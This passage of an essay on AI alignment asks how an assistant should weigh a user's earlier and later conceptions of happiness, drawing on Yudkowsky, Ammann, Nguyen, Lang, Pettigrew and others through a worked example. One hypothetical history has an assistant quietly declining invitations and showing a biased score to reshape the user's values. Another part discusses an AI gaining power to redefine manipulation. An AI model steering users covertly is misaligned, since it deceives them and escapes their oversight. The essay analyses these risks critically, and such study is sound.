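The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied idealisation to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. He begins with a person who wants a diamond and picks box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense, the person wants box B. He argues that an AI should similarly look for what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

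The "coherent" requirement means that the AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and be reluctant to act where they conflict or where the extrapolation is very uncertain. Yudkowsky called that uncertainty "spread". He also considered "distance", roughly how far the extrapolated wish is from anything the present person would recognise or accept.

He was not writing about how one person should spend her evenings, but both ideas apply to Ines. If careful reflection could lead her to either calm or friendship, depending on where she started, the spread is wide and an assistant should not push her towards either. If the assistant predicts that she would end up wanting something she now finds baffling, it has even more reason not to act on that prediction without her.

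Carroll and colleagues class coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a correct extrapolation. Yudkowsky proposed letting people's wishes about extrapolation guide that decision too. But developers would need an initial method for finding those wishes, and different ones might lead to different answers.

### Fixing the target with a theory

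Someone might say that this effort is unnecessary because happiness does not depend on anyone's conception of it. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. An objective-list theory counts certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, as good for people whether or not they want them. On either theory, Ines can change her mind about happiness without changing what makes her life go well.

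Brandt himself had a reason to move in this direction. He thought that a benevolent person should aim at others' happiness rather than at satisfying as many of their desires as possible, because desires change so much over a life. He imagined a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, and noted that nobody planning for the boy's lifetime well-being would give that desire much weight.

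Hedonism settles what counts as happiness, but what gives Ines pleasure can still change. If she now enjoys quiet evenings more than she ever enjoyed dinners, a hedonist should call the year a success, whatever she used to think. An AI that aimed at her pleasure would no longer gain by changing only her idea of happiness. It could still gain by changing her tastes, and it would have reason to prefer pleasures that are easy to supply.

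It would also have to rely on her reports, because nobody can measure the pleasure in an evening directly, and a year of quiet may have changed how she rates the same pleasure.

An objective list, like a questionnaire with fixed parts, is harder for the assistant to exploit. A calendar can show how often Ines sees her friends, but only she can say whether she felt close to any of them. The theory also needs a weighting of friendship relative to calm, and people who reject that weighting would have an AI promoting someone else's idea of a good life.

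### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

Developers have to write down some answer, even if it is less exact than a philosopher's. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, tells Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It also says that when people come to rely on Claude, it matters whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection.

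This is closest to the second family, because the user judges after reflection. It also draws a little on the objective list. The constitution describes fostering isolation as corrosive and encouraging genuine connection as a form of care, which is a reason to worry about Ines's lost friends even if she doesn't.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's Model Spec, organised around five values that include faithfulness to human intent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the new version's main passage on reflection in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). Under this passage, the model should consider how users might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, the model can point out to someone about to send an angry email that they might regret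 it later.

But under the Spec, the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. So OpenAI's approach is also closest to the second family, but it treats the idealised user's views as advice and leaves the decision to the actual user. This avoids the worst problem with full-information accounts, because if the prediction is wrong, Ines gets an unnecessary question instead of a year of unwanted dinners.

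One smaller rule resembles the first family. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. This rule compares the model's answer with the one it would have given without its memory of the user, which is much easier to check than how the user's life would have gone without the AI.

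Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to handle difficult ones. Ines's case is difficult because, while a pause to reflect helps someone who is angry for an evening, she has been calm for months and would probably approve of her year after any pause the assistant suggested. The documents also describe how the models are meant to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to KIberblick, and the online edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* includes a similar warning about Claude.

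### The facts that would decide Ines's case

If we judge the quiet year by the priorities Ines would have reached without the AI, it was a success only if she had at least a 30% chance of coming to love calm anyway. That figure assumes she would otherwise have kept her old life, with its ratings of 7, 6 and 5. If the stressful project was about to wear her out, the alternative to the quiet year was worse, so a lower chance would be enough.

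We could check some of the relevant facts. Her old messages might show that she was already making excuses to stay at home before she installed the assistant, and a study of similar people without one could show how often such priorities change in a year. Nothing in her story so far suggests that her priorities were already changing. Until such evidence turns up, a sensible estimate of the chance that she would have changed without the assistant is below 30%, and by this standard the assistant failed.

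Her verdict on reflection is less certain. It would depend on whether she still loved calm after learning how the assistant had run her calendar and which friends had given up on her. She could also try seeing people more often for a few months, if she were willing, though the trial would influence her too. If she then went back to her quiet evenings, that would count in the assistant's favour, but it would not show that she would have chosen them over the sociable year.

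Developers can act without settling either question. To stop rewarding the assistant for changing Ines's priorities, they need only a forecast that its actions cannot affect, such as the crude assumption that she will stay as she is. Judging whether the change was good for her would also require the forecast to be accurate.

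## The case for judging how the change came about

If Ines had asked the assistant to help her learn to enjoy quiet evenings, the natural shifts objective would still have counted the change against the assistant, even though she had chosen to change. On another view, the authority of a conception of happiness depends on whether the person reached it in an acceptable way, not on whether it came first, came last or matches a forecast.

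This view can distinguish Diana's trainer from Bob's conspiracy theories, which the reward model could not do. If Diana signed up for a trainer and can dismiss it, she has some control over what it does to her, whereas Bob never asked anyone to change his beliefs.

### Ammann's value change problem

The alignment researcher Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She bases this on three premises, which also appear in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect which changes occur. For example, an AI can select the information people see or bias how they think about it.

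Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution works rather than what it achieves. A voter can think that a government won its election fairly but is making terrible decisions. Ammann wants a similar notion for values because a change in someone's values also changes the standard they would use to judge the result.

She illustrates it with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely until he loves the music as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Most people would object to what happened to Elsa but not to what happened to Daniel, so they can't be objecting to jazz itself.

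Ammann thinks the main difference is self-determination, meaning how far a person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult then weakened her ability to turn back.

A third listener, Finley, watches whatever a recommender system suggests and is obsessed with jazz within weeks. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to explore jazz either, and the company chose the videos partly for profit. Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees. Many users of AI assistants are probably in Finley's position, since they asked for help with something else and changed along the way.

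Her claim also covers changes that an AI prevents. She draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds. In one example, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it bases its suggestions only on the values he already has, he is less likely to discover something he would have come to love. This is a mild form of lock-in, and George may never notice it.

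Self-determination can be too strict a test. Someone might reasonably choose a change that they cannot stop halfway, just as they might cross a hanging bridge where stopping is dangerous. Ammann takes this objection seriously and accepts that her criterion would rule out some good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. She still prefers to keep the criterion because she thinks giving it up risks much worse outcomes.

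A more basic objection is that ultimate values don't change at all. On this view, people don't want to lose the things they value for their own sake, so what they call a change of values is a change in how they pursue those things. Someone who wants society's rules to evolve, for example, has a fixed preference about how they should evolve. Real people are too confused to have perfectly fixed values, but they should still, on this view, try to work out what their ultimate values are and then protect them.

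Ines's two sets of weights conflict even if she always wanted a satisfying life and has only changed her mind about how to get one, because a value that general doesn't determine how much friendship she should give up for calm. She may also have valued her friends for their own sake. And if her ultimate values include a preference about how her other values may change, that preference is itself a standard of legitimacy, so appealing to her ultimate values doesn't answer Ammann's question.

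### When a score becomes the value

People sometimes choose to let something else define their values, but it can also happen without a choice. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but followed the step count because it was clearer than anything competing with it.

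Nguyen defines value capture by three conditions:

1. Someone has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings present them with an explicit version of some value, which is usually simplified or expressed as a number.
3. They adopt that version unmodified, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

The problem with value capture is that the person stops asking whether a measure serves what they care about. People get most of their values from parents, friends and teachers and then adapt them, so getting a value from outside isn't the problem. Using a simple measure is also fine if the person stays in charge of it. Someone who wants to feel less stiff might count steps for a few months, then ask whether their body feels any better and drop the count if it doesn't.

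Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied what happened after a magazine began ranking American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants often had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterward, most simply aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them. Some were responding to employers, who also care about rankings, but Espeland and Sauder found that a majority seemed to care about the rankings directly.

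Suppose Ines's assistant shows her a happiness score every evening. The score mostly measures calm, because her phone can record her sleep, heart rate and free hours but not whether a friend understood her. At first she only glances at it. By spring, she is turning down a Thursday dinner because it would spoil a week of good scores, and by autumn, when she calls a week happy, she means that it had a high score.

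In that case the score has become accurate because Ines has adopted its definition of happiness. In January it was a crude measure of what she meant by the word. Developers who compared the score with her own ratings over the year would see the two converge, and might conclude that they had improved the score.

Capture can also leave a person's stated values unchanged. Nguyen describes an academic who always says that he cares about truth and understanding but judges each of his articles by its citations. Nguyen calls this application capture. Ines might likewise tell anyone who asked that friendship deserves a weight of 0.5, as she did on her first day, but use the score to decide which invitations to accept. A questionnaire about her priorities would then show no change.

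A daily score might look acceptable by Ammann's criterion if Ines bought it knowingly and could switch it off. Nguyen counts voluntary capture as capture, because the person has still given up the work of fitting a value to their own character and circumstances. He accepts that giving this up is sometimes worthwhile, since Fitbits do seem to make people walk more. But his argument shows that consent at the start isn't enough, and that Ines would need to keep reviewing the score afterwards.

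Ammann, drawing on Nguyen's earlier work, explains that a precise measure makes that review harder because people focus on what it measures and notice less of what it leaves out. If Ines no longer notices that she misses long conversations, she can still correct a score that ignores them, but she sees no reason to.

### Changes that people cannot see

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, make awareness a basic condition. They study people who use AI to support their decisions, and divide autonomy into two parts: the skills to make good decisions and values that are really one's own. Many philosophers have asked whether a person's actions fit the values they hold at the time. Buijsman and colleagues also ask how the person came to hold those values.

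They admit that philosophers disagree about what makes a change authentic, but propose that the person must at least be able to become aware of it. Otherwise the person cannot judge whether the change fits their practical identity, the central commitments that guide how they see the world and act. A value shift is inauthentic if the person takes it on without being able to make that judgment. The worry has some support, because people in experiments often fail to notice that an AI has influenced them.

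They consider these shifts in values more worrying than a loss of skill. A doctor who depends on a diagnostic system can rebuild the skill by practising without it, but someone whose values have shifted may not know which values to restore, and may resist restoring them because they now partly hold the new ones. The risk may be greatest for people outside the Western societies whose norms language models tend to reflect.

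Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026), in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, summarise and answer two criticisms by the philosopher Aboodi. He argues that such shifts may be a problem when they result from manipulation, but that they are not a problem separate from manipulation. He also argues that concern about authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to Western societies, so it is strange to worry about them on behalf of everyone else. Buijsman and colleagues answer that alienation from one's own identity is a problem designers need to take into account, whether or not anyone was manipulated.

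The importance of the first criticism depends on what counts as manipulation. If manipulation requires an intention to steer someone, an assistant that changed Ines as a side effect of keeping her evenings free did not manipulate her, and Aboodi's position would give no grounds for objecting. Some philosophers also count carelessness about how one influences people as manipulation. On that definition, the two sides would agree about many real cases.

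The second criticism would be stronger if the condition required people to invent their own values, but it only requires that they be able to notice a change. A man who was raised to think of happiness as doing right by his parents has as much reason as anyone to want to know that an app is weakening his attachment to that idea, even if he never chose it.

A change is suspect if the person cannot detect it, but even one they can detect, as Bob might detect his, may have come about badly.

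### Dropping anchor or chasing the horizon

An assistant that talks with its user could try to find out which kind of change has taken place. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) considers AI advisors that help people live by their own values. Such an advisor would keep one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to become, and would give advice to help them move toward becoming that person. Both models need updating as the user changes, but it is hard to know when to update them.

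Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An advisor can "drop anchor" and preserve the values the user started with, but then it ignores real changes of heart. Or it can "chase the horizon" and adjust to whatever values the user holds now, but then it accepts every excuse.

His example is a user who aspires to be a vegetarian and asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The advisor reminds her of her aspiration, and she replies that she doesn't recognise herself in that description. Lang gives three possible explanations:

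- The advisor's models were wrong about her, or not detailed enough.
- The models were right, but her values have really changed.
- The models are still right, but she denies it because she doesn't know herself well or is suffering from akrasia, the philosophers' term for acting against one's own better judgment.

If she says she never held the value, that suggests the first explanation, and if she says she no longer holds it, the second. But someone making excuses could say either, and may believe it. Living by one's values often feels too demanding when it means giving something up, so people easily go from thinking "this is too hard for me" to thinking "this was never right".

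Lang uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's work on akrasia and aspiration to tell excuses from real changes. Callard distinguishes two kinds of conflict. A visitor with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but she can value both. The lapsed vegetarian's conflict is deeper, because the taste of meat doesn't matter at all from the point of view she endorses but matters a great deal from the other. She can't resolve it by weighing the reasons, since each point of view leaves out the other's reasons. Akrasia is endorsing one point of view while acting from the other.

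Callard defines aspiration as the effort to acquire a value that one doesn't yet fully grasp. An aspirant acts on what she calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial sense of something they will understand fully only later. Daniel had such a reason to keep listening to jazz. So a point of view that a person doesn't endorse may be a temptation or the beginning of a new value. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that doing so is wrong. Lang therefore wants an advisor to support the user's endorsed point of view by default, but to let other points of view challenge it.

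His remedy is for the advisor and the user to reason together. The advisor asks the user what she used to believe, what she felt when it gave its advice, and what has changed. She has to give it reason to believe that her values are new, but she doesn't have to defend them. The more abrupt, significant and poorly explained the change, the more explanation the advisor can ask for. A sense of having betrayed herself suggests akrasia, while a sense that the old aspiration now feels foreign suggests a real change, though neither is proof. If the answer remains unclear, the advisor can leave its models as they are, but it can't overrule her decision.

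This would work well for Alice when she suddenly demands fast food. It works less well for Ines, whose weight for calm rose from 0.2 to 0.7 over a year, or by about 0.01 a week, so no single week's change would have been large enough to prompt a question. Lang mentions that values can shift too gradually for people to notice, but a burden of proof that rises with abruptness is lightest for those changes. An assistant could correct for this by comparing Ines's current priorities with those she had on her first day, as well as those from last week, and by asking more questions about changes it had helped to cause.

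An assistant can also make its description of a user come true by telling it to them, which Lang calls the interference problem. If the assistant tells Ines that she is someone who needs peace, she may assume that it knows her better than she does and start living that way. Lang thinks developers can manage this by making advisors restrained by default and letting users choose how much influence the advisor has. He also points out that advertisers, friends and family already influence people all the time.

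The philosopher Matthieu Queloz has replied that such advisors could manipulate people "under conditions of unequal power", an objection that Lang (2025) takes up in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*. The comparison with friends is weakest here, because a friend who encourages Ines to stay in more doesn't get a higher score when she later says she is happy. If training rewards the assistant for her satisfaction, the assistant is helping to decide whether to accept a change that it benefits from.

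### Who decides what counts as manipulation

Developers might try to teach an AI which ways of influencing people are acceptable. Armstrong considered this approach in his work on splintering and found that it leads to a regress.

Suppose Ines's assistant can ask her either "Have your evenings been restful?" or "Is there anyone you miss?" Both questions are honest, but the assistant can predict that the first will lead her to emphasize calm and the second will lead her to emphasize friendship. By choosing the question, it therefore chooses what it will learn about her happiness.

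The developers could then give the AI examples of questions that people have labelled as manipulative or fair, and require it to ask only the fair kind. New kinds of question will come up, so it will sometimes have to show people new examples to label, and it can predict how they will label those too. The developers could ask people to judge whether the AI presented the examples fairly, but it could predict those answers just as well.

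Armstrong argues that if the AI keeps getting more capable, it will eventually be able to get any answer it likes using only questions that count as fair. It will also be able to determine which questions people count as fair in future. People will then have nothing left to teach it, because it will know that it could have got them to teach it the opposite. He suggests that the AI would have to complete the definitions by its own judgment, perhaps with extra caution.

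If an AI can change what people count as manipulation, it can make its own influence legitimate by their standards. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges changes by how they came about. The AI's caution would help only if it had already learned what to be cautious about.

One way to stop the regress is to keep the definition out of the AI's reach. Lang reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He considered letting users personalise an advisor's theory of how values change, and found this self-defeating. The advisor would have to use its old theory to approve the new one, and by approving it would give up the authority that the approval depended on. So developers have to settle on a theory in advance, one that neither the users nor the advisor can talk the other out of. But a fixed definition will become outdated, and a capable AI may find forms of influence that nobody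 thought to include. People who don't depend on the assistant could revise the definition from time to time.

Developers can also remove the AI's reason to choose one question over another. Under the path-specific objectives described earlier, an assistant gains nothing by changing Ines's priorities, so it has no incentive to ask about rest in order to get a particular answer. It could still influence her by accident, but having someone else choose the questions could reduce that risk.

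Some of the relevant facts don't depend on what anyone says. For example, nothing Ines says later can change whether the assistant told her about the invitations it declined. Rules about conduct, such as a duty to report every refusal, are therefore harder to get around than a rule against whatever users would call manipulation.

An AI powerful enough to influence the people who write the rules and inspect the records could defeat all of these measures, but a calendar assistant lacks that influence. For systems like it, the regress is a good reason not to let an AI learn what counts as manipulation from its own users, but it doesn't show that legitimate changes can't be told from illegitimate ones.

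### Two histories of the same year

Suppose that before Ines installed the assistant, she had begun to suspect she was filling her week out of habit. She asks it to help her try a quieter month. It shows her each invitation before declining it, and at the end of the month it asks whether she wants to continue. In March she misses her friends and brings the dinners back, then finds them tiring and drops most of them again. By December her ratings are 4, 5 and 9, and her weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

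In another version of events, she asks the assistant only to make her happier. It finds that free evenings raise her ratings with the least effort, so it declines invitations without telling her and shows her a daily score that is higher on quiet days. Her friends gradually stop writing. By the time she notices, she doesn't much mind. Her ratings are 4, 5 and 9, and her weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

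Ines lives the same life in both histories, but it should be judged by different weights. In the first, she directed the change, knew about it and could reverse it, as she did in March. Her later weights are therefore a fair standard for the year, and by them her life improved from 5.4 to 7.7. In the second, she didn't direct the change and could see little of it. Her later weights shouldn't count in the assistant's favour, so her earlier ones are the best available record of what she wanted, and by those her life got worse, from 6.3 to 5.3.

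A legitimate change can still be a bad one. In the first history, Ines could have reasoned her way into loneliness with every invitation in front of her. The assistant would then be much less to blame, but Ines would still have lost her friends, and an objective-list theorist would say that her life had got worse.

Even if the change was illegitimate, the assistant shouldn't quietly steer Ines back towards her friends, because that would change her a second time without her involvement. It should tell her what it did, show her the invitations it declined and stop declining them without asking. If she still prefers quiet evenings after that, it should respect her choice.

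The original story falls somewhere between these two. The assistant helped Ines decline invitations, which suggests that she knew about at least some of them, but she had asked for more happiness, not a different idea of it. The assistant's logs would record whether she saw what she was turning down and whether she ever tried to change course.

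## The case for counting earlier and later conceptions together

The history of Ines's year may never be clear enough to show which of her two conceptions of happiness should be the anchor. A designer who can't choose between them could give each some weight.

### A person as a group of selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued his time with friends, but he had seen other people come to value time with their children more after becoming parents. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) argues that someone in this position should choose as if on behalf of a group made up of their past, present and future selves.

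These selves don't need to pool their beliefs, because a person's present beliefs should already reflect what they learned earlier. Their values do need combining, since a self whose values counted for nothing would have a fair complaint. Pettigrew therefore scores each way a life could go by a weighted average:

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

Here s is one way the person's life could go, Uᵢ(s) is how much their self at time i would value it, and the weights α add up to 1. The person should choose the option with the highest expected U.

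His main example is Aneri, who is choosing between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She currently values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. But people tend to take on values that suit their work, and if she joins the police, she will come to value that job at 10. Conservation work would leave her values as they are. If her present self has weight α, her future self has weight 1 − α and her past self has none, the police job scores 3α + 10(1 − α). This is higher than the conservation job's score of 5 whenever α is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

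Pettigrew defends averaging on the principle that a compromise should be no further than necessary from the views it combines. He shows that if a compromise isn't a weighted average, some other compromise is closer to the values of every self. The proof relies on measuring the distance between two sets of values in the same way as the distance between two points in space, a choice he defends separately.

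Aneri is choosing for herself, while Ines's assistant chose for her. Nudges are closer to Ines's case. Pettigrew has also used this account to look for an alternative to Sunstein's test, because a nudge can pass that test merely by changing people's values so that they approve of it.

### Two plans for Ines

The quiet year lowered Ines's happiness by 1.0 on her earlier conception and raised it by 2.3 on her later one. If the earlier conception has weight w and the later one has weight 1 − w, the overall change is −1.0w + 2.3(1 − w), which is positive when w is below about 0.70. Even someone who gave the earlier conception twice the weight of the later one would judge the year a slight improvement.

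That compares the year only with no change at all, but the assistant might have done something better. Suppose it had taken over her bills, errands and travel bookings and left her dinners and her project alone. Friendship would have stayed at 7 and achievement at 6, while calm would have risen from 5 to 7.

| | Change by her earlier conception | Change by her later conception | Change with equal weights |
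|---|---|---|---|
| The quiet year (4, 5, 9) | −1.0 | +2.3 | +0.65 |
| The errands plan (7, 6, 7) | +0.4 | +1.4 | +0.90 |

The errands plan beats the quiet year when the earlier conception's weight exceeds about 0.39. Between 0.39 and 0.70, then, weighting supports what the assistant did but also shows that the assistant missed a better plan.

These figures count both conceptions for every life. Pettigrew's own rule differs slightly, because it scores each possible life only by the selves who would exist in it. If Ines would have kept her earlier weights without the assistant, her old life scores 6.3 at both dates. The quiet year scores 5.3 by her earlier self and 7.7 by her later self, so it scores higher than her old life only if the weight given to her earlier self is below about 0.58. If the errands plan would also have left her weights unchanged, it scores 6.7 at both dates, which is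 higher than the quiet year once the weight given to her earlier self exceeds about 0.42.

### Setting the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality places very few limits on the weights. He instead offers considerations that may help people set them, based on Parfit's idea that we have reason to care more about the selves we are more closely connected to.

One such connection comes from sacrifice. Pettigrew thinks abandoned values can still count, though some philosophers, including Brandt, hold that they should count for nothing. He imagines Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician and gave up time with her school friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. She owes her university place partly to the work she did for her music, so Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable for her to give her old ambition some weight. He also argues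 that people are sometimes obliged to give weight to past selves whose sacrifices have benefited them. If Ines can have quiet evenings only because she spent years in stressful jobs, her earlier self has a claim of this kind.

Shared values are another connection between selves. Fernando wants to sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity, but he expects that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. If the weights depended only on how far away each self is in time, a future Fernando who felt strongly enough could always outweigh the present one. Pettigrew avoids this by giving a self less weight the further its values are from those of the person choosing, so the older Fernando's weight shrinks as his feelings become more extreme.

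This could restrain an AI that tries to raise its score by making someone wildly enthusiastic about a new way of life. But the weights depend on when someone sets them. On Ines's first day, she has little connection to the later self who loves calm, so that self gets little weight, while a year later the same is true of the earlier self who put friendship first. This isn't a problem for Pettigrew, because the weights are those of the person making the decision at the time. But a developer reviewing the year still has to decide which point in the year to measure Ines's connections from, which is close to the original question of which conception should be the anchor.

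### Letting each self judge only its own life

The philosopher Krister Bykvist rejects this sort of pooling across possible lives. He starts with a person who would prefer to be single if they married, and to be married if they stayed single. Bykvist (2006) concludes in *Prudence for changing selves* that people choosing for their own good should ignore what they would think of a life if they were not living it.

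*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) compares such lives by how the person would feel about each one while living it. Suppose that if this person married, they would rate marriage at −2 and single life at 0, and that if they stayed single, they would rate marriage at 8 and single life at 6. Whichever they chose, they would prefer the other. Bykvist would ignore those preferences and compare only the −2 they would give marriage if married with the 6 they would give single life if single, so single life is better.

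Under the rule, Ines's old life scores 6.3 by her old weights, and the quiet life scores 7.7 by her new ones. The quiet life is therefore better by 1.4, and it also beats the errands plan. But it only ties with the sociable life described earlier, which Ines would also have rated 7.7 after a year with her friends.

Bykvist has a good objection to consulting selves who never exist, but it doesn't show that the earlier Ines should have no say. If you love your life and regret nothing, he asks, why should it count against that life that you would have hated it if you had led a different one? The earlier Ines, though, did exist, and she lived through the first weeks of declined invitations. Bykvist also simplifies his cases by assuming that people keep the same attitudes throughout each life, and he sets aside conflicts between attitudes at different times for another occasion.

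His rule would also be dangerous as a target, because an AI could score well by producing whichever person is easiest to delight. Bykvist has a partial defence, since he assumes that the attitudes he counts have already passed tests such as rationality, autonomy and authenticity. A love of calm that Ines acquired through hidden refusals might fail those tests. But then the result depends on how the change came about, which the designer could not establish.

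### Giving every self a veto

A more cautious approach is to act only when all of a person's possible selves would agree. Carroll and colleagues propose a rule of this kind, which they call ParetoUD. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which a policy π has if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable state of mind θ

EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of the policy when the person in state of mind θ scores every step, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. So every self the person could become must find the policy at least as good as inaction. Doing nothing always passes this test, even when a better policy exists, so the rule also requires the AI to choose a policy that is Pareto efficient among those that pass, meaning no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

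The quiet year fails because Ines's earlier self loses 1.0, and no gain to her later self can make up for it. The errands plan passes because her earlier self gains 0.4 and her later self gains 1.4. The Ines who would have emerged from a sociable year also approves of it, though she gains only 0.2. The plan would pass under any weights she might give to friendship, achievement and calm, because it raises one of them and lowers none.

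ParetoUD doesn't forbid influence, so an assistant could change what Ines cares about if all her reachable selves welcomed the result. It also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which kinds of influence are legitimate. According to Carroll and colleagues, each of the other objectives they compare can lead to policies that fail this test by leaving at least one version of the person worse off than without the AI.

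But the rule permits fewer policies the more a person's possible selves disagree, and often it permits none. Bob's natural self vetoes every attempt to show him conspiracy theories, and Diana's tired self on the couch vetoes every nudge from her trainer, including those she would later be grateful for.

The rule could block even the errands plan. After a year of having everything done for her, Ines might come to prize self-reliance and object to the plan. The rule gives this later Ines a veto if she is reachable, however unlikely she is to come about. Bykvist's objection applies fully here, because the assistant would be denying the real Ines some help out of respect for someone who may never exist.

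The rule also favours inaction even when inaction is harmful. If the stressful project was making Ines ill, one reachable self who saw exhaustion as necessary for success could block any plan to cut her workload. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative. They suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

### Measuring how far the conceptions diverge

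Before choosing any of these rules, a designer might want to know how much the disagreement matters. Armstrong's work on reward splintering includes a formula for this, which he meant an AI to use for detecting when the possible meanings of its reward had come apart:

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

Each r is a candidate reward function, and f(r) is its weight. Armstrong gives more weight to candidates that are simple and closely match the labelled examples, using f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)), where d is the distance from the labels R and c is the candidate's complexity. The term m(r) is the highest expected score that any policy can achieve under r. The first half of the formula takes the score of the best policy for each candidate and adds up the weighted scores. The second half finds the single policy that scores highest under the weighted mixture of candidates. The result is never negative,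 and it is zero if one policy is best under every candidate.

Ines's two conceptions can serve as the candidates, with a weight of 0.5 each, and the quiet year and the errands plan as the available policies. The best policy under her earlier conception is the errands plan, at 0.4, and the best under her later one is the quiet year, at 2.3, which gives an average of 1.35. The best single policy for the mixture is the errands plan, at 0.9, so the divergence is 1.35 − 0.9 = 0.45.

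The figure of 0.45 is the average loss, in points on Ines's scale, from having to serve both conceptions with one plan. The loss is unequal: the plan is the best one under the earlier conception but falls 0.9 short of the best under the later one. If only one conception were correct, and each were equally likely to be, 0.45 points would also be the most worth giving up to find out which before acting. Armstrong wants an AI to become more conservative, or ask people for guidance, once the divergence passes some threshold.

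The number doesn't determine which conception the designer should follow, and it depends on which plans are available. It would be 0.50 if the only alternative to the quiet year were doing nothing. It also depends on the weights, and peaks at about 0.55 when the earlier conception has a weight of 0.39, where the two plans tie.

A low divergence can also be misleading. If an assistant weights each conception by how well it matches all the ratings collected so far, each month of ratings from the changed Ines lowers the weight of her earlier conception. Once that weight has fallen to 0.1, the divergence is only 0.14. The assistant would see little reason for caution, even though it had caused the agreement itself.

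### Whether the scores are comparable

Averaging assumes that a point means the same thing under both conceptions. This assumption seems safe in Ines's case because all her ratings run from 0 to 10 and both sets of weights add up to 1, so the worst possible life scores 0 and the best scores 10 under either conception.

Pettigrew considers this way of matching scales, which he calls the zero-one rule, and rejects it. He imagines Michael, who keeps thinking of more horrifying things that could happen. Each new horror gets the score of 0 and pushes up the score of everything above it, including a lemon ice cream, even though Michael doesn't value the ice cream any more than before. In the same way, we can't tell from the 0 to 10 scale whether Ines now cares about her life as a whole more or less intensely than before.

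Suppose she has come to care twice as much about everything, so that each point by her later conception should count double. The quiet year then gains 4.6 by that conception and the errands plan gains 2.8. With equal weights, the quiet year now wins by 1.8 to 1.6, although the two lives are the same as before and only the size of a point has changed.

Pettigrew would have the person compare differences. Ines might judge that her liking for the quiet life has grown by the same amount by which she once preferred her old life to it. Two judgments of this kind, about different lives, would be enough to put both sets of scores on the same scale. He thinks people can reasonably be expected to make them. But Ines would have to remember how strongly she used to feel, and she would be making the comparison after a year with the assistant.

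ParetoUD avoids this difficulty. Each self compares a plan only with inaction, and only by its own scores, so doubling one self's points changes nothing.

### Adding votes

Weighting also gives an AI a new way to raise its score. If every week's self counts equally, an assistant that changes Ines after ten weeks leaves her earlier self with a weight of 10/52, or 0.19. That is far below the 0.70 needed to reject the quiet year, and it keeps falling the longer she uses the assistant. Pettigrew notices a milder version of this in Aneri's case, because people usually choose a career early in life, when their future selves greatly outnumber their past and present ones.

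Developers could prevent this by fixing the earlier conception's total weight in advance, for example at 0.5. Under Pettigrew's rule, the errands plan would then score 6.7 and the quiet year 6.5, so the assistant would have no reason to prefer the quiet year. But if it could get Ines to rate the quiet life above 8.1, the quiet year would score higher again. Fixing the weight therefore reduces the incentive to influence her but doesn't remove it. Under ParetoUD, adding selves doesn't help an AI, because each added self has a veto.

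### Who chooses the weights

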